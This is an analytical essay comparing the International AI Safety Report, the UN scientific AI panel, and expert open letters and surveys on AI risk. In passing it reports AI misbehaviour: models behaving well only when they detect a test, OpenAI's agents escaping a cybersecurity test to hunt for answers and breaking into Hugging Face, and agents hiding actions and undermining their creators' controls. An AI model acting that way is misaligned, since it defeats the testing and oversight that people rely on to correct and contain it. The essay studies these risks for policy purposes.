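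A more important problem is that nobody can tell how far the members agreed. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it. Members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous". A broad consensus of forty people could mean 39 of them or 25, and the number could vary from point to point.

The panel also came close to prescribing policy. It wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and it described a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. The platform may well be a good option, but the suggestion would have been more persuasive from a body outside the UN.

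Some of the UN's publicity made stronger claims than the panel did. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, said in a UN press release that the realities the panel described were now "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The panel's job was to review other people's research, not to repeat their experiments. A review can show that several studies agree, but it can't rule out that they all share a mistake.

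### Loss of control in three texts

The February Safety Report, the UN panel's July report and the panel's first thematic brief, from September, all discuss loss of control, but in rather different ways.

In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a type of malfunction and give it an eight-page section. They find that models increasingly recognise tests, so a developer could approve a model that behaves well only when it detects one. Other researchers can check this finding by rerunning the tests, whatever they think about the chance of a catastrophe.

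The UN panel's July report covers the subject much more briefly and less consistently. The summary warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", which suggests that none exist, while a later chapter calls them "underdeveloped", which suggests that some exist but need more work. The panel also wrote that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as they gain more freedom to act, but gave no probability or level of confidence. A climate panel author would have had to use a standard term for the finding's certainty.

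The July report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is only partly independent of the February 2026 International AI Safety Report, which limits how far it can confirm the earlier findings. It cites the Safety Report at least seven times, including in the passage that introduces loss of control as a risk. It also borrows the idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for solid evidence may find it is too late to act.

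In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The panel published a brief analysing the incident just over two months later, in September. The brief defined loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release about the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

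The panel concluded that basic cybersecurity was missing and that safeguards aren't keeping up with capabilities. More worryingly, it also concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

The incident supports the first lesson more directly than the second. It began in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, where the agents were apparently looking for the test's answers. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the guardrails were deliberately weak. The break-in therefore proves that agents can escape from a test and attack a real company, but it is little evidence of how often they would do this in ordinary use. For the second lesson, the panel had to combine the incident with earlier research on misaligned agents, which is a reasonable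 way to argue.

The definition also makes agreement easier. By the panel's definition, people could have lost control of AI agents even if they eventually stopped them, because stopping them once doesn't mean they could do it reliably. Many people use "loss of control" to mean that humanity permanently loses its power over AI. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, and it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. Experts who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.5% and at 50% could both sign such a text, so a minister couldn't use it to decide which of them to believe.

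The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", accepting less polish so that it could publish sooner. That was probably the right choice, because governments needed an analysis of the incident while they were still deciding how to respond, and the panel's next annual report isn't due until May 2027.

### How the two processes compare

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
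|---|---|---|
| Mandate | From the governments at Bletchley; no policy recommendations | From the General Assembly; "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| Selection | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The secretary-general recommends members; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Final say on the text | The chair | The members, by "broad consensus" |
| Government influence | Britain provides most of the secretariat; nominees comment on drafts | States appoint the members and can change the mandate, but don't approve the text |
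| Speed | About one full edition a year, with shorter updates | One report a year, with briefs when needed |
| Scope | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts, except military uses |
| Disagreement | Nominees could add footnotes or an appendix under the 2024 rules | A general statement that members needn't endorse every point |

Neither process produces a consensus in the strict sense. The Safety Report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, writers, advisers or the governments that supported it. It is best read as a careful summary by a team whose leader settled the disputes. The UN panel claims that its members broadly agree, but the claim is less convincing because the panel doesn't explain how it measured their agreement.

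The UN panel has more political weight because nearly every region of the world helped choose it, and 117 governments voted for its members. The Safety Report goes deeper into the risks it covers. A government would do better to start with the Safety Report if it wanted to know how the evidence on AI deception had changed, but would learn more from the UN panel about why its hospitals weren't benefiting from AI.

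### The same people in both places

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. If he is wrong about an important question, both could repeat the error, and governments might think two separate groups of scientists had reached the same conclusion.

Other people have had roles in both the Safety Report and the UN panel. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who sit on the panel, were senior advisers on the 2026 Safety Report. In July 2025, India's nominee to the Safety Report was Balaraman Ravindran, who is also on the panel, and the UN's nominee was Gill, who now coordinates the panel's secretariat.

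Some overlap is useful because shared members make it easier for the two bodies to coordinate. The Safety Report's team, for example, could narrow its scope because it knew what the UN panel would cover. Bengio has much less power at the UN, where he is one of forty members and shares the chair with a journalist. The case for a change is stronger at the Safety Report, where the 2024 rules gave him the final decision on every sentence. A co-chair more sceptical of catastrophic risks would make it harder to dismiss the report as one man's opinion.

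The UK AI Security Institute, which provides most of the Safety Report's secretariat, also runs the Alignment Project. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, advises that project, and it gave a grant to his nonprofit, LawZero. The report lists his position at LawZero, and there is no sign that the grant influenced the text. But the chair of an independent assessment would ideally have no financial connection to the agency that helps produce it.

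### Who hosts and who pays

Nine of the 14 people named in the secretariat of the 2026 Safety Report work for the British institute, and the other five are at Mila, the Canadian AI institute that Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the report's copyright. The British institute is now part of the prime minister's office, so if it still provides the secretariat for the next edition, some of the staff who coordinate the edits will work for the head of one government.

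British ministers have no right to change the report's text, and nominees from 28 other countries would probably notice if they tried. The greater risk is that a prime minister could stop paying for the report. Governments rely on it every year, so it shouldn't be as easy to cancel as the Alignment Project's second round was. Shared funding from several countries would make it safer.

The UN panel has a wider base but depends on voluntary contributions. Its donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel named these donors without giving the amounts or any conditions. The panel's report also didn't include declarations of the members' interests.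 This matters because some members, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, come from the private sector.

Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of improper influence. They want the panel to publish each member's interests and set up a permanent committee on conflicts of interest, with rules for when a member must step aside. Other scientific bodies show that this is practical. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, while the climate panel has a committee that reviews its own experts' declarations in confidence. Full publication seems the better model for AI, because so many of the leading experts have worked for developers or taken money from them.

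The critics disclose connections of their own. Dignum served on the UN advisory group that first recommended the panel, and the website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network.

They also worry that governments might filter the panel's findings, as they do with the climate panel's summary. The resolution gives governments no power to approve the text, and the panel says it had full discretion over the content. States can still influence the panel in other ways. The General Assembly can reconsider its terms of reference during a session that begins in September 2027, well before the members' terms end in February 2029. If the panel offended several powerful governments, its mandate or donations could shrink.

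The secretariat's location is also unsettled. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, member states wanted to draw on several UN agencies rather than have the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run it. That office coordinates it anyway. Tucker and colleagues point out that the office has its own policy agenda, and they want its work clearly separated from the panel's science. Having the drafting staff answer to the panel on content is a good start.

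### What each one leaves out

Tucker and colleagues also argue that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave too much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and too little to the inequality and everyday harm that existing systems cause. This is a fair description of the publicity, but less so of the report. The panel's *Preliminary Report* page presents the failure of safeguards to keep up with AI's capabilities as the "central warning", and some headlines were about catastrophe. But only two of the report's eight main findings are primarily about the behaviour and testing of advanced AI. The others cover subjects such as the concentration of AI in a few countries, poor service in most languages, disinformation and children's rights.

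The critics have a stronger case when they say the panel played down disagreement. The panel did report conflicting research on jobs: one study found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while a Danish study found almost no effect. But it didn't present competing views on loss of control, although experts disagree about that at least as much. The panel says its mandate includes recording scientific disagreement, so it could reasonably add a page of dissenting opinions to its next report.

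The UN panel uses about 35 pages to cover crop forecasts, AI toys, chip factories, deepfakes and weaknesses in operating systems, so a specialist on any of these subjects will find the treatment thin. Thematic briefs can make up for this, and the panel has said it may write some on child safety, the environment and whether governance works in practice. But its forty members have other jobs and can write only a few briefs each year.

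The Safety Report, by contrast, acknowledges that AI is already useful in healthcare, science and education but leaves the details to others. The UN panel now does much of the work on benefits, but this division of labour is hard to justify when the same use of AI produces both the benefit and the harm.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an experiment that illustrates why it helps to report benefits and risks together. Nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye took part. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, and those whose chatbot gave hints and guided them step by step did 127% better. But on a later test, the group with the ordinary chatbot did worse than students without AI, apparently because they had learned less. The step-by-step version greatly reduced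 this harm. A school choosing a chatbot needs to know both the practice gains and the test results, and a report limited to either benefits or risks might leave one of them out.

The UN panel's most serious omission is military AI, which the General Assembly put outside its mandate. The panel can assess whether a criminal might use AI to attack a power grid, but not whether an army might, even if both would use the same model. It also can't examine how an army might lose control of an AI system connected to weapons, which could be one of the most dangerous cases. Governments would probably have found it much harder to agree on a panel that could study military AI. The Safety Report's 2024 rules contain no similar ban, so its chair could decide to cover military systems in a future edition. He would have trouble finding evidence, because the governments that nominate his advisers keep most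 of it secret.

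## Open letters and joint statements by experts

An expert statement is a short text in which named people declare a shared view without first reviewing the research systematically. Experts can write and sign one themselves instead of waiting for an official panel. The writers of a scientific assessment have to go through the evidence and describe where it conflicts. Survey researchers put the same question to a sample of experts and count those who disagree as well as those who agree. A statement records only the people who agree, so it is quick to produce and easy to misread.

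### From draft to signature

A few people who share a concern usually draft an open letter. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed, said the group drafted the letter after talking to people in AI and computer security, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. The signatories came from 34 countries, but nearly 70 of them, about one in six, were Canadian. Drafters circulate letters through their contacts, so a letter drafted in Bangalore would probably have had different signatories.

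People invited to sign a mass letter normally receive a finished text and can only sign or decline, while participants in a small meeting can argue over the wording first. An April 2026 conference on nuclear and biological security produced a set of principles without participants' signatures. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* that the conference secretariat adopted the principles on the basis of discussions among more than 100 experts. The organisers therefore didn't need every expert to agree on every sentence, but readers can't tell how many would have signed.

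Organisers also have to check that signatures are real. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a letter asking AI developers to pause training their largest models for six months. Early versions of the list of signatories included Xi Jinping and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, neither of whom had signed.

Publishing a letter costs little, but holding a meeting means paying for flights, rooms and interpreters. In either case, it helps readers to know who funds the organisers. Reuters reported in 2023 that Elon Musk's foundation was the main funder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Musk was among the letter's best-known signatories.

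### Five meetings of Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are small, closed meetings that each end with a signed statement. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Four more have followed.

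Participants in the IDAIS dialogues write their statements within days. At Venice in September 2024, they based the statement on their first day of discussions, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and presented it to a group of policymakers on the second. In London in April 2026, the scientists and governance experts drafted and signed their text within three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). This schedule leaves no time for a review like the climate panel's, which takes 16 weeks. But people who would never sign a stranger's letter may sign a text they helped to write, which matters a great deal when some of them live in China and others in the United States.

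| Meeting | Main demands | Research funding |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, shutdown of systems that cross red lines | At least a third of developers' AI research budgets for safety, and at least the same proportion from governments for academic and nonprofit work |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five specific red lines | At least a third of the AI research budgets of developers and government funders |
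| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, ways to verify developers' claims | Global funds that grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurance from developers, red lines that others can verify | Investment in research on AI that is safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Legally agreed thresholds for testing and delaying models, controls on access, screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Sustained government funding for research on safeguards against biological misuse |

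The funding demand has become less precise over time. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the one-third demand, which Bengio, Yao and others had also made in a paper that month, so the two texts don't give the figure independent support. The Beijing group kept the figure, the Venice group replaced it with "a significant fraction", and the London group named no amount. A vaguer demand is easier to sign, but nobody can tell whether a government has met it.

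The red lines became more precise before they became vaguer. The Ditchley group asked for red lines without drawing any. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from Beijing, has five. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
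- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things

OpenAI's agents may have crossed the Beijing group's fourth red line when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That depends on what counts as serious loss, which the group didn't define, and no institution is responsible for deciding.

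In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice group focused more on institutions, asking states to cooperate on safety research separately from their competition over AI capabilities. The group also proposed that developers submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community a system is safe, before releasing a model above certain thresholds. No existing method can produce such an argument for a frontier model, so a strict version of this rule would stop these releases until someone developed a method that could.

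The scientists had previously placed the danger mostly in the future, but in Shanghai they warned that some existing systems could undermine their creators' controls and tended to do so, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety company, sees this as a sign of greater urgency, though it isn't neutral because its chief executive signed the Shanghai text.

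The London group predicted that non-state groups with minimal capacity would gain some state-level means of cyberattack "within the next year", or by about April 2027. Readers can check this prediction, whereas most expert statements don't include one they can test. If it turns out to be wrong, governments will have a reason to trust the group's next forecast less.

### Who was in the room

The published lists for the first four meetings contain 106 signatures from only 58 people. Bengio, Russell, Yao and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield signed all four texts. So did Fynn Heide and Adam Gleave. Heide runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, where the forum began. The four texts are therefore much weaker evidence of agreement than they would be if separate groups had signed them.

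Not all of the Venice signatories are senior scientists. They include four members of the Safe AI Forum's staff and the president of the Berggruen Institute, which helped host the meeting. It would be better to list organisers separately, since they have an obvious reason to want a signed text.

The forum became an independent nonprofit in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The Packard Foundation, a large American charity, has since given it two annual grants totalling $450,000 for the dialogues (*SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, Packard Foundation). That is a small sum by the field's standards, and Packard is not one of the few donors that most safety researchers depend on.

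Translation can also introduce discrepancies into joint statements. In English, the London signatories say that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The official Chinese translation, which appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is presumably a translator's mistake, and the recommendations don't depend on either figure, but it is awkward in a text meant to show that Chinese and Western experts agree.

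### Short texts and long lists

The best-known mass statement is a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Its signatories, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. People who disagreed about nearly every policy could sign it because it included no policy proposals. It also gave no probability of extinction, so it is a poor guide to how likely the signatories thought extinction was.

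In September 2025 over 200 people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026. They included ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. None of those companies' chief executives signed, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, notes that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had backed the extinction statement and that Musk had signed the pause letter. She sees the call for binding rules as the crucial difference between those statements and this one. Even this call did not specify the red lines, although many of its signatories had already agreed on five in Beijing.

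The Future of Life Institute went further a month later, with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that such AI could be developed safely, as well as strong public support. The organisers didn't say what kind of consensus they meant or who would certify it. Members of the public could sign too, and well over 100,000 people did.

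| Text | Main demand | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training the largest models | Over 1,000 at launch |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | Over 350 at launch |
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | Five specific red lines, with steps to enforce them | 24 |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | A binding agreement, with the lines left open | Over 200 |
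| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until two conditions are met | Over 800 at launch |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | An international body for containment standards and incidents | About 400 |

The number of signatures a text receives depends mainly on who may sign and how hard the organisers recruit. Longer, more specific texts do not always receive fewer. The Beijing statement and the red lines call did, but the pause letter made a demanding request and still had more names at launch than the extinction statement. Specificity has a clearer effect on who declines to sign. Company heads signed the extinction statement, a single sentence that committed them to nothing, then mostly avoided texts that would have restricted their companies.

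Over 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement on the speed of AI development, when it appeared in July 2026. They know more about unreleased models than most professors do, and some of them own shares that could lose value if development slowed. Their signatures are therefore more persuasive than the same number from people with nothing to lose. But the leading developers employ many thousands of people, so the list can't show what most employees think.

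The October 2026 letter is the most specific of the mass statements, and unlike the extinction statement, it is detailed enough for an official to start drafting a rule from it. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the signatories want the most advanced models to be initially "air-gapped", meaning physically cut off from outside networks, and placed under independent oversight. The proposed body would set containment standards for the industry and keep a register of serious security incidents, which would eventually be public. In the meantime, the signatories want organisations that develop or test models capable of cyberattacks to adopt strict containment standards immediately.

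### What a signature proves

A signature shows that a named person was willing to publicly associate with a text. That can be enough to refute a claim that no serious expert holds a view. After two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award signed the 2023 extinction statement, it became much harder to dismiss worries about extinction as science fiction that AI researchers didn't share.

A list of signatures can't show how common a view is, because signatories choose themselves and organisers seldom publish the number who declined. Suppose 20,000 researchers are qualified to judge a claim. Organisers could collect 400 signatures if 2% of the researchers believe it and all of them are reached, or if 80% believe it and only 500 are reached.

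Refusals to sign are hard to interpret even when they are visible. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the 2025 meeting in Shanghai, which his laboratory helped host. IDAIS lists him as a prominent participant but not as a signatory. He may have objected to a sentence in the statement, or his position may have made signing difficult.

LeCun has argued that the recent security incidents were mainly engineering failures rather than signs of an existential risk, which helps explain why he did not sign the October 2026 letter. The letter's signatories partly agree. They call some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks, though LeCun and the signatories may still differ on whether the incidents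 call for an international body.

### Asking people who didn't volunteer

Surveys deal with some of these problems. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences about the future of the technology, including how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Wanted safety research prioritised more |
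|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited researchers who had published at six leading venues and offered each participant $50. The payment should have brought in some people who cared little about safety and would never have signed an open letter.

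Most of the people invited to take the survey didn't answer. Support for giving safety research a higher priority would have been only about 11% if all of them had opposed it, and about 96% if all of them had favoured it. The true figure is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but the response rate alone can't rule them out. Even this range usually can't be calculated for an open letter, because the number of people asked is unknown.

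The survey's definition of safety research was also broad, covering bias and policy as well as existential risk. A researcher who wanted more money for fairer hiring software could have answered "more", and so could one who feared extinction. The survey therefore supports higher priority for the area as a whole, but not for any particular part. Respondents were also judging against the level of effort in 2023, before the recent growth in funding.

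Answers to the survey's questions about extinction depended on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5%. Other respondents were asked only about cases where this happens because people can't control AI, and their median answer was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, and writing machine learning papers doesn't make someone a good forecaster, so the answers are better read as a sign of widespread concern than as careful estimates.

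AI Impacts has received grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the main funder of AI safety research. But it publishes its questions and response rates, so critics can check its method for bias. Even with a response rate of 15%, its surveys are much better evidence of what AI researchers believe than any of the open letters.

### Evidence and company interests

Critics complain that letters rely on famous names instead of evidence. The London statement lends this some support. Its signatories mention "controlled studies" in which AI helped people plan work with viruses, but the English text that Tsinghua published doesn't identify the studies, so readers would have to search for them to learn how large the effect was.

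Other writers can mistake the signatures on a joint statement for evidence. In their review of proposed AI treaties, Scholefield and colleagues write that advanced AI faces less oversight than other high-risk sectors, and cite the pause letter and the extinction statement in support. The extinction statement is one sentence long and doesn't mention oversight, so its signatories didn't endorse this claim by signing, though they may well have agreed with it.

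Defenders can reply that a letter is meant to get attention and that the evidence is available elsewhere. Some statements do include evidence, such as the Shanghai text, which presented several case studies of AI systems undermining human control.

A paper with many authors can combine the authority of a letter with an argument that readers can check. In September 2026, 22 authors from companies and universities published one on the intelligence explosion, a possible process in which AI systems speed up AI research, leading to even better AI systems. Readers can accept one step of such an argument and reject another, which they can't do with a one-sentence statement. An author normally takes responsibility for much more text than a signatory does, so 22 authors may have put in more thought than several hundred signatories. But co-authors, like signatories, are self-selected, and their number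 doesn't show how many colleagues disagree.

The other main criticism is that statements about extreme risk serve AI companies. In 2023 Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI research team, argued that large companies were using fear of extinction to win rules that would burden their open-source competitors. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors said the pause letter distracted people from harm that companies were already causing. Musk added to the suspicion by signing the letter in the same month that he incorporated a new AI company, xAI.

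The criticism fits some statements much better than others. A chief executive who signs the extinction statement makes the company's product sound powerful and accepts no obligation in return. The criticism is much harder to apply to the October 2026 letter, which would require companies to isolate their models and report their own failures. Many signatories also have no product to sell, and Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. One useful test is how much the signatories would have to do or give up if the text were put into practice.

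### Influence or coincidence

Few statements on AI can be shown to have changed a policy. The evidence should show that the policy came after the statement, that the government wasn't already planning it, and that the text left some trace, such as an official who used it or an unusual idea that reappears in the policy.

The demands with numbers or dates are the easiest to check. No frontier developer announced the six-month pause. Nearly three years after the Ditchley group asked developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, Anthropic was using about 6% of its research computing for safety. Less than three months before the red lines call's deadline, scientists were still asking for an international body, arguing that voluntary commitments weren't enough.

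Other demands were met, but probably for reasons that had little to do with the statements. The Ditchley group proposed a global network of safety research institutions, and seven months later governments agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. But when the group made its proposal, Britain had already set up the taskforce that became its own institute, and was about to host the summit at which governments discussed such bodies. The Venice group proposed funds that combine public, corporate and philanthropic money. Britain's Alignment Project resembles this idea, but Britain had announced its first safety grants programme four months before the Venice meeting.

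Shortly before the October 2026 letter, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had also suggested a "technology stability board" with incident reporting, according to BetaKit. If Canada now pursues the board, the letter may have helped, but it was not the source of the idea. Four days before the letter, however, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the bloc's existing AI law was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

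It is also hard to tell how much influence "Pacing the Frontier" had. Two months after it appeared, Anthropic's chief executive promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. He may have been responding to pressure from employees, but OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, and the break-in would explain the promise at least as well.

The extinction statement's influence is easier to trace. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament and proposed a global panel on AI risk, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The statement gave her a convenient way to justify the proposal, but she might have spoken about AI without it, since the EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021.

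Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the founders of IDAIS, made the strongest claim of influence. In FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice statement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, he said that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' texts as a reference when writing policy, but he gave no example.

The scientists presented the Beijing text to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, though this may have been only politeness. In July 2025, just after the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, the World AI Conference in the same city released an action plan that called for more investment in safety research. Its drafters probably did not have time to use a statement signed only days earlier, but they could have read the previous ones.

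Xi Jinping has since spoken about the danger of losing control of AI, which DigiChina's *Forum* calls his first known mention of that risk. One contributor doubts that he meant what safety researchers mean, because Chinese leaders seem to be moving towards a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. If that is right, the leadership may have adopted the scientists' phrase without its original meaning.

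The dialogues may have had more effect through the people who attend them than through their statements. Signatories of the Shanghai statement include two senior staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body that helps write Chinese AI standards. The head of Singapore's AI safety institute signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and the experts who later met in Singapore to agree on research priorities adopted an idea similar to one in the Venice statement, that there are areas where rivals can cooperate. Several scientists from the dialogues helped plan the Singapore meeting and may have brought the idea with them, though they may already have held it before the Venice statement was written.
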